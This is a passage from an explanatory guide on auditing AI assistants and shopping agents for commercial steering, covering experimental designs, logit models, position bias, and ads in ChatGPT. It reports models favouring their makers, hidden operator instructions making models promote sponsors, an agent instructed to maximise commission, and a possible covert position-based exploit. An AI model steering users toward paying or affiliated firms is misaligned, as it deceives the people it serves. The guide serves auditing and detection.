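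Measuring real accounts can also change them. Google disabled some personalisation for the volunteers' searches because they passed through the researchers' equipment without encryption, so the 11.7 points are a lower bound. With an assistant, the auditor's question becomes part of the member's history, and a request for a hotel in Rome may lead to weeks of unwanted advice about Rome. A temporary chat would avoid this, but if it also switches off the member's memory and history, it removes what the panel was meant to test. To limit the risk to privacy, software on the member's computer could pick out the hotel's name from the answer and send the auditor only that.

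Auditors can also replay donated requests through simulated users. They remove identifying details, create a second version with one fact changed, and send both versions from matched new accounts. This gives them a controlled comparison that uses real wording, but it leaves out the donor's stored history. It works best for the opening message, because the donor's next message may no longer make sense once the assistant replies differently.

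## Changing the options on offer to uncover the order of preference

Besides varying the simulated user, an auditor can keep the user the same and vary the options. If an assistant recommends one pair of headphones out of ten, the auditor doesn't learn whether another pair came close or whether the second choice also came from a paying firm. To find out, the auditor has to make the same request many times with different products available.

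Changing the options also helps with outcome-based tests, where the auditor needs to know what users would otherwise have got. If the assistant recommends a paying firm's product, the auditor can exclude every paying firm's products and see what the assistant recommends instead.

### Excluding winners, comparing pairs and drawing subsets

The simplest design is to remove the recommended option and ask again. The assistant first chooses among ten pairs of headphones, then among the remaining nine, and so on. Nine requests produce a full order, because the ninth is a choice between the last two pairs. A tenth request, with only one pair left, shows whether the assistant would recommend that pair at all.

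A single pass takes few queries but is unreliable, because assistants change their picks even when the options stay the same. If an assistant picks Sony in 40% of conversations and Bose in 35%, a single pass puts Sony first only 40% of the time. The auditor should repeat each step until one product is clearly ahead, then remove it.

Alternatively, the auditor can ask about two products at a time. Ten products make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, or 90 requests if the auditor asks about each pair in both orders. This design can reveal preferences that don't fit any ranking, such as Sony over Bose, Bose over Sennheiser, and Sennheiser over Sony. Its main weakness is that each request names both products, so the auditor doesn't learn whether the assistant would have found either one on its own.

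Asking in both orders is essential. An assistant that always chooses the first product it sees will choose each product half the time, so the totals will make it look indifferent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) left a small Llama model out of its comparisons between models because position drove the model's choices.

Random subsets usually provide more information per request than pairs. Suppose the auditor offers a random five of the ten products each time, in random order. In 90 requests, each product appears about 45 times, and any two products appear together about 20 times, compared with twice in the pair design. Each answer also shows one product beating four others. A dominant product is absent from about half the requests, so the auditor can see what the assistant recommends without it.

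| Design | Requests for ten options | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding each winner | 9 per pass, including the first | Which option would replace the current pick | A chance result early on affects the later steps |
| All pairs, in both orders | 90 per pass | Direct preferences between two options, including circular ones | Few users ask this way |
| Random subsets of five | Any number | How much each feature of a product counts | The auditor needs a statistical model to combine the answers |

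### Why "anything but that one" is a different request

In a chat, the easiest way to exclude a product is to reply "anything but that one", but this changes both C, the candidate set, and u, the user, when the auditor meant to change only C. If the assistant has just recommended a $350 pair from Bose, it may infer that the user dislikes Bose or can't afford $350. If it then recommends an $80 pair, it may be responding to that supposed complaint rather than giving its second choice.

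The earlier answers also stay in the conversation. An assistant that has just praised noise cancellation may look for another product it can recommend for the same reason. After several rejections, it may ask a question instead of naming a product. Even a follow-up that rejects nothing can change the choice. Parikh found that asking "Which one would you pick?" led models away from their usual brands.

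Starting a fresh session for every request, with memory turned off, avoids most of these problems. The auditor can put the exclusion in the opening message and give a reason that reveals nothing about the user's taste: "Which wireless headphones should I buy? The Bose QuietComfort Ultra is sold out." Naming a brand might still draw the assistant towards similar headphones. As a control, the auditor can say that a product the assistant never picks is sold out. If that changes the other products' shares, the wording itself is affecting the recommendations.

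The auditor can offer five random products by pasting their descriptions into the request. This gives precise control over the options and their order, but it bypasses the assistant's own search.

### How the conditional logit works

An auditor can't simply count wins across different subsets, because a product that happened to face weak rivals will win more often. The conditional logit, a statistical model that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974, corrects for this. It treats each choice as a raffle. Every option holds a number of tickets, and its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets in that draw:

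P(j | C) = w_j ÷ (sum of w_k over all options k in C).

w_j is the number of tickets, or weight, of option j. This weight stays the same from draw to draw, while the other options change. An option with weight 2 wins two times in three against a single option with weight 1, and one time in three against four of them.

The weight depends on the option's features. The auditor gives each option a score, such as

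V_j = β₁·rating_j + β₂·ln(price_j) + φ·F_j,

where F_j is 1 for products in the favoured group and 0 for the rest, and sets w_j = exp(V_j). Adding to the score multiplies the number of tickets, so each feature raises or lowers an option's weight by a fixed factor. Software then finds the coefficients β₁, β₂ and φ that make the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose ten pairs of headphones are equal in every other respect, and two come from firms that pay the operator. With one ticket each, the two paying pairs would together win 20% of the time. The auditor finds that they win 25%. If each of them holds w tickets and the other eight hold one each, then

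2w ÷ (2w + 8) = 0.25,

which gives w = 4/3. Each paying pair behaves as if it held a third more tickets than a rival. On the log scale, φ = ln(4/3) = 0.288.

The weight is easier to compare between audits than percentage points, because the same weight adds a different number of points depending on how many products are on offer. Here a weight of 4/3 adds 5 points to the combined share of the two paying products out of ten. In a choice between one paying product and one other, it adds 7 points, raising the paying product's share from 50% to 57%.

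To express the weight in money, the auditor compares it with the price coefficient. Suppose β₂ is −1.62, a realistic value for an AI shopping agent. Cutting the price to a fraction λ of its original level adds −1.62 × ln(λ) to the score. This equals 0.288 when

λ = exp(−0.288 ÷ 1.62) = 0.84.

Belonging to the favoured group therefore helps a product as much as a 16% price cut, or about $33 off a $200 pair. The firm could instead charge 19% more than an otherwise equal rival outside the group and be recommended just as often.

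As in any attribute-based test, φ also includes any unrecorded strength of the paying firms' products, such as a famous name.

Buecheler and colleagues measured price equivalents directly, without fitting a logit. They showed language models two pairs of headphones, or two coffee machines, with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, to find the price at which the model chose it only half the time.

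The method reveals differences that don't show up in choice rates. Six kinds of added wording each won at least 95% of the choices at equal prices, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The same could happen in a steering audit if an assistant nearly always picks a paying firm's headphones over an equal pair. Its choice rate can't rise much further, but the auditor can still find out how much extra it would let the user pay. Buecheler and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o and other older models, so their percentages are less useful than their method. An outsider can't change the prices in a live shop, and would have to use a mock shop or supply the product descriptions.

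### When similar options mislead the model

In the raffle, the ratio between two options' chances depends only on their own tickets, so adding or removing other options can't change it. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption is reasonable when all the options differ from one another about equally, but it fails when some are near-copies.

Suppose an assistant picks a Sony pair and a Bose pair equally often, and the auditor adds the same Sony pair in silver. The model gives the silver pair the same chance of being picked as each of the other two, so Sony's total share rises from a half to two thirds. A sensible chooser would split Sony's half between the two colours and pick Bose as often as before.

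This mistake can hide steering. Suppose the two paying pairs are one model in two colours. The shopper then has nine distinct products to choose from, and an assistant with no preference would recommend the paying firm's model 11% of the time. An auditor who expects 20% would calculate a weight of 1/2 and conclude that the assistant penalises firms that pay. If payment had pushed the share from 11% to 20%, the auditor would calculate a weight of exactly 1 and find no steering.

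Removing an option is a good way to test the assumption. Suppose one paying firm's pair gets 28% of the picks, another's gets 12%, and the other eight products share 60%. If the auditor excludes the first pair, the model predicts that the second will get 12 ÷ 72 = 17%. If it gets 35% instead, most of the first pair's picks have gone to the other paying firm. This may be because the two pairs are similar, or because the assistant favors whichever paying firm's product is available. To tell which, the auditor can exclude a non-paying firm's pair that is just as similar to the second pair. If similarity is the reason, many of the excluded pair's picks should also go to the second pair.

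A nested logit, which groups similar options and models the choice between groups separately, can handle near-copies. It still assumes that features trade off at a constant rate, which may not be how AI agents choose. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which covered 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, found that price mattered somewhat less when agents could also use ratings. This suggests that agents may check ratings first and compare prices mainly when ratings don't settle the choice. A single price coefficient would average over the two situations, and the price equivalent could be wrong in both.

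### The ACES experiments

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Amine Allouah, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, used the conditional logit to study AI shopping agents. Qiu and Mei cited this paper on agents' dislike of sponsored items. Its simulator, ACES, shows an agent a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. The agent has to buy one for someone with no particular requirements.

The researchers took real products from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines, and created 500 random scenarios per category. In each scenario they shuffled the products' positions and changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They also attached three kinds of tag at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's endorsement) and a warning that few were left.

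On a real shopping site, better products often get better positions and more flattering tags, so it is hard to tell whether an agent is responding to the product, the position or the tag. In ACES, the same toothpaste has a flattering tag in some scenarios but not in others. The researchers also gave every product its own constant in their statistical model, to account for the appeal of its brand and title.

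They ran the main experiments in August 2025 on three models that have since been replaced. The table shows what their estimates imply for a product that starts with a 10% chance of being selected.

| One change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the second row to the first | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
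| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A lower price made all three models more likely to choose a product, with price coefficients between −1.61 and −2.19. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product to the top row offset more than a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of only 17%. The 0.288 in the headphone example roughly equals the effect that doubling a product's number of reviews had on Claude Sonnet 4's choices.

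The models' favourite positions also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row. It chose a product about five times as often there as in the bottom right corner, where it chose it 4.5% of the time. Moving the product from the bottom right to the top left corner gave only half that gain. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain-text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row.

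An operator could exploit this without naming any firm in its hidden instructions, by putting paying firms' products in the positions the model tends to pick from. Neither the user nor an auditor would see the order.

The penalty for "Sponsored" tags seems to conflict with CAVEAT, where an inferior product sold far better in a sponsored slot. Position may also explain this difference, because a sponsored slot gives a product both a label and a position. According to the ACES estimates, a product with a 10% chance of being chosen would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 if it moved to the top row and gained a "Sponsored" tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving it at about 11%. CAVEAT used a different shop, so this is only a possible explanation.

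The user's instructions can change how large a price cut a commercial advantage is worth. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore position and prioritise price, its price coefficient went from −1.74 to −5.64. A weight of 4/3 would be equivalent to a 15% price cut without that instruction and a 5% cut with it. An auditor who reports a price equivalent should therefore also report the exact request.

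### How a model update can look like steering

While Besbes and colleagues were working on the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The researchers repeated their tests with the same products, shuffling the positions again. The preview version had been slightly less likely to pick a product from the top row than from other rows, while the final version was more likely to. One Fitbit watch's share of the picks fell by 25 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine's by 26. The office lamp picked most often changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory.

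If Sunmory had started paying a commission that week, an auditor could easily have blamed the commission. Products that nobody pays to promote provide a partial check. If their shares also move sharply on the same day, an update is a more likely cause.

Newer versions of the agents make some mistakes less often. When eight products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one 64% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed 0.5% of the time. But when the only difference was that one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to pick it 29% of the time.

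The main patterns held when Besbes and colleagues extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. "Sponsored" tags still reduced a product's chances of being chosen, the shop's endorsement still raised them, and the effect of position still varied by model.

The effect of an option's position varied widely across studies from 2026. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two percentage points, while the older GPT-4o lost eight points in one task. Most of the models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* spread their choices fairly evenly across positions and showed less position bias than the human participants. But in *Advertising to Agents*, a study of how agents choose software tools, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first of two neutral listings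 by 60 points, or roughly 80% to 20%.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. A position that doubles an option's weight raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 67% when two options are evenly matched, but only from 95% to 97% when the option is already a clear favourite. Tests with an obvious right answer will therefore show small position effects even in a model that relies on position to break ties. Many product recommendations involve closely matched options, so an auditor should still shuffle them.

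*3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, November 2026) reports that three Claude models chose from the same 20 Shopify products 1,980 times in all, and that each model had a different favourite. Because one company makes all three models, the disagreement can't come from a difference between developers. An auditor who compared two assistants built on different Claude models might see a similar difference and mistake it for steering. Different favourites don't necessarily mean very different preferences, though. With an average of 660 picks per model, two products with shares of 11% and 12% could easily swap places by chance.

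Agents can also agree on which products are good without agreeing on the best one. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) describes tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which, 73% of the time, an agent chose a product that at least one other agent also chose.

### What a sandbox can't show

A sandbox such as ACES measures a model's preferences under the researchers' instructions, but the product people use adds the operator's hidden instructions, a live catalogue and often a record of earlier conversations. The ACES agents saw one page, didn't scroll or read reviews, and knew nothing about the shopper. The researchers also left out extended reasoning because it slowed the models down, although a deployed assistant may well use it.

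A deployed agent has to choose which options to consider, whereas a sandbox usually supplies them. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines whether agents that search the web for options pass over a provider whose product meets the user's request because they prefer certain sources. If an agent never visits a small manufacturer's website, a test that puts the manufacturer's headphones on the page will not reveal this.

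The agent may not look closely at every product on the page. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma with eight language models. When the instruction was vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost, the models were less likely to choose the product with the lowest unit price. ACES showed the agent every price and rating without such a cost. In the conditional logit, a feature that the agent never looked up would appear unimportant to its choice.

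Most sandboxes also leave out the commissions that operators can earn on real sales. *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (Manic, 2026) reports that Shopify pays the company behind a shopping agent 0.3% of orders for promoted products, and that stores can add more. Without these commissions, an experiment can't show whether an operator has adjusted its product in response to them. Live listings also change as sellers rewrite them to appeal to agents.

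Still, an auditor controls what is on offer in a sandbox and can run tests that would be difficult in a real shop, such as adding an option that no careful shopper would choose. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them, although Claude Opus never did. An auditor looking for steering could plant two equally bad offers, only one of them from a paying firm, and compare how often the agent accepts each.

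A sandbox can also help find the source of a preference seen in the deployed product. Suppose an assistant's website recommends the two paying firms' headphones in 35% of conversations. The auditor gives the underlying model descriptions of the same ten pairs, in random order and without the operator's instructions. If the two pairs still get 35%, the model may prefer them, perhaps because of its training. If they get 20%, the auditor should look at what the website adds, including its instructions, search tool and product data. The auditor can narrow this down by pasting the same ten descriptions into the website. If the share stays at 35%, the search tool is a less likely cause. If it falls to 20%, the most likely cause is the way the website finds or orders products.

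## Tracing a lopsided choice to a commercial interest

If an assistant recommends two paying firms' headphones in 35% of conversations instead of the expected 20%, the payments are only one possible reason. To attribute the gap to the payments, the auditor has to rule out the other causes or, better, see whether the gap changes when the payments do.

### Rival causes and how to separate them

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
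|---|---|
| Popularity in the training data | The preference remains with web search off, follows the brand name when the auditor changes the name on a page, and is as strong for equally famous brands that pay nothing |
| The pages the assistant retrieves | The preference appears only with web search on, and disappears when the auditor supplies a balanced set of pages |
| Listings written to sway models | The preference follows the description when the auditor gives it to another product, and disappears when all the descriptions have the same plain style |
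| Paid content from connected tools | The preference appears only with the tool connected, and the tool's results contain sponsored items or affiliate links |
| The model's preference for its maker | The model favours its maker's services more than other companies' models do, and changes sides when the auditor tells it that it is a rival model |
| The operator's instructions | The preference appears on the operator's website, but not when the same model gets the same options without those instructions |

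Popularity is often the hardest cause to rule out, because firms that can afford to pay an operator tend to be well known. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 questions based on Italian web searches to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with web search on and off. The models cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. They favoured popular brands even with search off, and turning it on didn't correct this. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) examined 40 ChatGPT answers that cited no web pages. One company appeared in 30 of them, another in 28, and a competitor in none.

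To distinguish the effect of fame from a preference that the operator trained into the model or wrote into its instructions, changing the brand name is more informative than turning off web search, which removes neither. In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages, and replaced the names on one page while keeping its facts. The page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. An auditor could use a paying firm's name in some runs and an equally famous non-paying firm's name in others. If fame is the whole explanation, the two names should rank about equally well. Both firms should be ones that could plausibly sell the product, because the models seemed to rank a page lower when the brand and the product didn't match.

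An assistant that searches the web can also pick up a preference from the pages it finds, and someone may have paid for those pages without paying the assistant's operator. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a network of accounts that publishes promotional articles for clients on three Chinese content platforms. They started by ordering two articles about a fictitious company and noting which accounts published them. They then asked nine assistants the kinds of question the network's articles are written to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. Answers from eight of the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time.

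Nobody knows how often those assistants would have named the clients without the articles. Tracing a preference to the search results doesn't rule out a commercial interest on the operator's part. Baidu, for example, runs both an assistant and a publishing platform whose articles its AI overviews often cite.

Sellers can also word their listings to influence models' recommendations. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of ten products, such as coffee machines, and changed one description at a time. Wording that suggested many other people had bought a product raised its recommendation rate by about 10 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of product. Wording that stressed exclusivity lowered it by 16 to 46 points. These averages include only products with a statistically significant change, so they overstate the typical effect.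 But Monaco and colleagues found that tailoring a page to AI made almost no difference. Their rewrites kept the facts the same, whereas a claim about thousands of buyers gives the model new information.

Connected tools are a less common source of paid content. *Ads for Agents* found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of the 101,363 open MCP servers it examined. But an agent that receives an ad may not be able to recognise it, because only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label and about 65% of the ad links hid their destination. Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, but asking to buy something rather than just naming it changed the ads about as much as changing the topic did. An auditor who compares answers with a connector on and off should therefore use identical requests and check what the agent sent to the tool.

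### When a model favours its own maker

A model may favour its maker's services even if nobody told it to. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had seven models write code that needed an outside service, such as speech recognition. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered suitable services for 15 of the scenarios. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in eight of them, which suggests a bias towards its maker, though Meta's Llama model also preferred Google to Amazon. The other five models leaned towards Amazon.

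Market share didn't explain these preferences either. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market and Amazon 32%, but Microsoft's service appeared in only 2% of the code for cloud hosting, while Amazon's appeared in more than 30%. An auditor should therefore compare a model with other companies' models, as Parikh did, before blaming its maker. If Gemini chose Google in 50% of tasks and other models did so in 35%, Google's commercial interest could explain at most the extra 15 points.

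*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes a more direct test. The researchers asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI models. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured its own name in more than 90% of the matches. Through the API, it showed no clear preference, apparently because it had no information there about which model it was. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

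If a model's preference changes with the identity the auditor gives it, payments from outside firms are an unlikely cause. The preference still benefits the operator, whether or not anyone intended it. Auditors also can't assume that every model favors its maker. In *Value Leakage* (2026), three Claude models judged an AI bubble less likely to burst when the question mentioned investing in Anthropic, their maker. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and a Gemini model leaned slightly against Google.

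### Signs of a hidden instruction

Wu and colleagues' flight experiment showed that a hidden instruction alone can make a model promote a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines that experiment and reports that a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

An outside auditor can use the same request as a test. Suppose an assistant recommends one flight, but its table shows another that is cheaper, faster and has fewer stops. The assistant can't have missed the better flight, because it included that flight in the table. It may have had an innocent reason for its choice, such as the airline's reputation. To find out whether a commission is responsible, the auditor needs to compare the assistant's behaviour with and without one.

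### How TourMart compares two messages about the same trip

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tried to measure the effect of commission with a simulated travel agency. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the booking agent. Liu instructed it to maximise the agency's commission, and it wrote each simulated traveller a message recommending a bundle of hotel, flight and extras. Liu paired each message with a plain template that recommended the same bundle and gave only the price, the commission rate and the extras.

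Another model read both messages on the traveller's behalf. It didn't decide whether to book. Instead, it scored the traveller's impressions of the bundle's fit, trustworthiness, risk and urgency, and a fixed rule turned those scores into a decision. The traveller accepts if

(u − p) + m ≥ τ·b,

where u is what the bundle is worth to the traveller, p is its price, b is the traveller's budget, and τ is the share of the budget that the traveller wants to gain from the deal. The message affects the decision only through m:

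m = λ × (0.03·fit + 0.015·trust − 0.025·risk + 0.01·urgency) × b,

with m limited to between −κ·b and κ·b. The parameter λ sets how strongly impressions count, and κ caps their total effect. Liu's main setting was λ = 1 and κ = 0.05, so a message could shift the perceived value of a bundle by at most 5% of the budget. The traveller also rejects any bundle that costs more than it is worth by over 10% of the budget, whatever the message.

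For example, a traveller has a budget of $1,000 and wants to gain at least $100. A bundle worth $580 costs $500, so the gain is $80. After the plain message, the reader scores trust at 0.9 and everything else at 0. This adds 0.015 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $13.50, for a total of $93.50, and the traveller declines. After the commission-driven message, the reader also scores fit at 0.5, which adds another $15. The total is now $108.50, and the traveller accepts.

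Liu tested only bundles close to the threshold, where a message could plausibly change the decision. With a larger Qwen model as the reader, travellers accepted 81 of 143 bundles after the commission-driven message and 70 after the plain one, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. With a Llama model as the reader, the difference was 3.50 points in the same 143 cases and 2.96 points in a larger sample of 270. The 7.69 and 2.96 figures come from different readers, so the drop between them doesn't show that the effect shrinks as the sample grows.

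### The exact McNemar test

In the sample of 270, the two messages led to the same decision in 262 cases. In the other eight, the traveller accepted after the commission-driven message and declined after the plain one. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split this lopsided if the type of message made no difference.

If it made no difference, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that all eight go towards the commission-driven message is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the test doubles this:

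p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 2/256 = 0.008.

A small p-value can occur with a small effect because the 262 unchanged decisions reduce the effect size but don't affect p. Here the effect is 8/270, or 2.96 percentage points.

With the Qwen reader, 12 decisions changed towards acceptance and one changed the other way, which gives p = 0.003. The first Llama result was 5 to 0, which gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625. That is the most lopsided split possible, so five changed decisions are too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Liu collected the larger Llama sample after seeing this result, so its p-value is somewhat less convincing than if Liu had planned that sample from the start.

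The test also treats the pairs as independent, although the 143 pairs came from only 88 scenarios. Liu therefore ran another test that swapped the two messages' labels for whole scenarios. It covered 36 combinations of λ and κ and allowed for the chance that one would stand out by luck. Both readers still showed significant effects, with a maximum of 10.49 points for Qwen. The cap made no difference at the main setting, because no message moved a bundle's perceived value by as much as 5% of the budget.

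### TourMart's checks on message quality

A broken message can distort the comparison. If the booking agent apologises for finding nothing suitable, for example, the traveller may decline for reasons unrelated to commission. Liu therefore set six checks and applied them to the Qwen agent and a possible replacement, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Check | Requirement | Qwen agent | Llama agent |
|---|---|---|---|
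| Output in the required format | At least 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Recommendations that identify a bundle | At least 80% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Median length of message | 10 to 200 words | 23 words | 6 words |
| Refusals or hedging | At most 20% | 55.9% | 8.0% |
| Different messages, as a share of successful ones | At least 30% | 74.1% | 4.0% |
| Messages that reveal internal codes | At most 20% | 0% | 84.6% |

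The Llama agent mostly repeated a very short message. After Liu told it to write two sentences of 15 to 40 words, it passed every check, but Liu did not repeat the steering experiment with it. All the steering results come from the Qwen agent, which failed the check on refusals by a wide margin even though Liu had relaxed the limit from 10%.

### Whether TourMart can audit a deployed assistant

Liu presents TourMart as a way to audit deployed travel assistants and suggests that a company could report "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations" per 100 sessions. The experiment doesn't support that wording, because both messages recommended the same bundle, so the number of recommendations couldn't change. The 7.7 figure counts extra acceptances, and only among travellers who were close to undecided.

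It is also doubtful that commission caused them. A direct test would have the same agent write one message with a commission to earn and another without. Liu instead compared an agent's sales message with a bare template, so the difference includes the effect that any friendly explanation would have. The template also disclosed the commission rate, which might put travellers off. The simulator could instruct the agent to put the traveller's welfare first, but Liu didn't use those messages in the comparison.

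The breakdown of the results adds to this doubt. The agent's messages raised acceptance by 14.55 points when it had the best information about travellers' preferences, but had no net effect when its information was moderately good. These groups are small, but an agent that knows what a traveller wants can explain why a bundle suits them, and an honest agent would do that too.

Nothing in the experiment was deployed in the usual sense, either. Liu wrote the instruction to maximise commission, a program invented the hotels and prices, and two small open models stood in for the public. Liu acknowledges that the results aren't evidence about customers of a site such as Booking.com. An operator could run its own assistant and instructions in the simulator, but an outsider doesn't have those instructions.

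Outsiders can still use the pairing and the McNemar test when they can get two answers produced under conditions that differ only in the incentive. They can look for changes that operators make for their own reasons, or become paying customers themselves.

### What OpenAI says about ads and answers

Advertising in ChatGPT is a good subject for such tests because OpenAI has made a clear claim about it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published when the first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February, states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." In a March update, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Neither result shows that the answers stayed the same, since users may not notice a change.

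The closest thing to an outside test is *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a study by SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. On 23 July 2026, SE Ranking collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, and 12,974 of those answers came with an ad. The answer above the ad cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of those cases and mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44%.

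These low figures show that the answers rarely cite advertisers, but they don't rule out that ads influence the answers. The study included no answers from before ads began or from a plan without ads, so we don't know how often the same advertisers would have been cited without them. If that rate would have been 1%, advertising might have more than tripled it, whereas if it would have been 5%, advertisers were cited less often than expected.

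Even if the assistant recommends advertisers more often than other companies, that doesn't prove that advertising influenced its choices. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains that the system chooses ads partly by the context of the conversation. Someone who asks how to find a hotel may get an answer that mentions Booking.com and then an ad for Booking.com simply because both suit the question.

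Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an academic audit that collected 3,602 ads with 91 simulated accounts. The audit compared the ads shown to accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups. This comparison does not show whether advertisers do better in ChatGPT's answers.

Auditors have some reason to check OpenAI's statements independently. In February, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. In July, Deda found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts and 28.76% of prompts about news and politics. OpenAI may have changed the rule, or may not have counted those prompts as sensitive, but an auditor who relied on the February statement would have been wrong in July about where ads appeared.

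### Advertising that begins in some places first

OpenAI introduced ads in one group of countries after another, so an auditor can compare countries where ads have begun with countries where they haven't. The auditor could follow a fixed group of firms that advertise in ChatGPT and measure their share of its recommendations in both.

| | Before ads | After ads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where ads began | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
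| Countries where they did not | 21% | 23% | +2 points |

The estimated effect of advertising is

(27 − 20) − (23 − 21) = 5 points.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. An auditor who looked only at the first row would attribute all 7 points to advertising, although something else, perhaps a model update, seems to have raised the firms' share everywhere. Comparing only the two "after" figures would mix the effect of advertising with any lasting differences between the countries.

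The calculation assumes that, without ads, the firms' share would also have risen by 2 points in the countries where ads began. Nobody can observe this directly, but the auditor can check whether the share followed the same trend in both groups of countries in the months before the ads. The auditor can also run the same calculation for firms that never advertised, in product categories without ads. If their share also rises by 5 points more where ads began, advertising is probably not the cause.

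The assumption can fail even if the earlier trends match. The firms might start a large marketing campaign in the same countries at the same time, which would produce more web pages about them for ChatGPT to find. OpenAI might also release a new model first in the countries with ads.

This design can also miss real steering. If OpenAI trained one model to favour advertisers and used it worldwide, the share might rise from 20% to 27% where ads began and from 21% to 28% elsewhere. The estimate would be zero because both shares rose by seven points. The design can detect only an influence that is stronger where ads are present.

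The date when ads started in a country may be unclear. OpenAI said on 7 May that it would bring its ad pilot to the United Kingdom in the coming weeks, and announced the British launch on 11 August. But *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) had already listed Britain among the countries with ads on 15 June. An auditor who used the August date would include two months with ads in the "before" period, which would hide part of any effect. It is safer to collect answers regularly and record the first ad seen in each country.

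Countries without ads are also becoming scarce, now that ads have reached 31 European markets. The auditor can instead compare subscription plans, because ads appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus or Pro. This still requires answers from before and after ads began, because paying users may get different models. If the advertisers' share rises by 7 points on the Free plan and 2 points on Plus in the same country, the estimate is again 5 points. This assumes that OpenAI didn't change the two plans' models in different ways.

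When ads began, OpenAI let Free plan users turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. Where that choice is available, the auditor can open many similar accounts and turn ads off in a random half. This avoids comparing accounts across countries or plans and needs no data from before the ads. It would show whether an account's ad setting affects its answers, but would miss an influence that reaches every account.

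### Dates when partnerships begin

Some incentives start on a known date for a single firm. If a hotel chain announces that it will pay an assistant's operator commission from 1 June, the auditor can collect answers from April onwards and compare the chain's share of recommendations with that of similar chains. The auditor should choose the date and the comparison chains in advance, because assistants change so often that a search through old data will usually find a jump somewhere.

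Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* shows the danger of inferring a commercial motive from timing. The marketing agency looked back over 206,412 ChatGPT responses and found that the average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4 starting on 1 December 2025. It interpreted this as preparation for the ads that OpenAI announced on 16 January. But a change to web search made for reasons unrelated to advertising could also raise the number of citations. The rise also doesn't show that future advertisers gained more than other firms.

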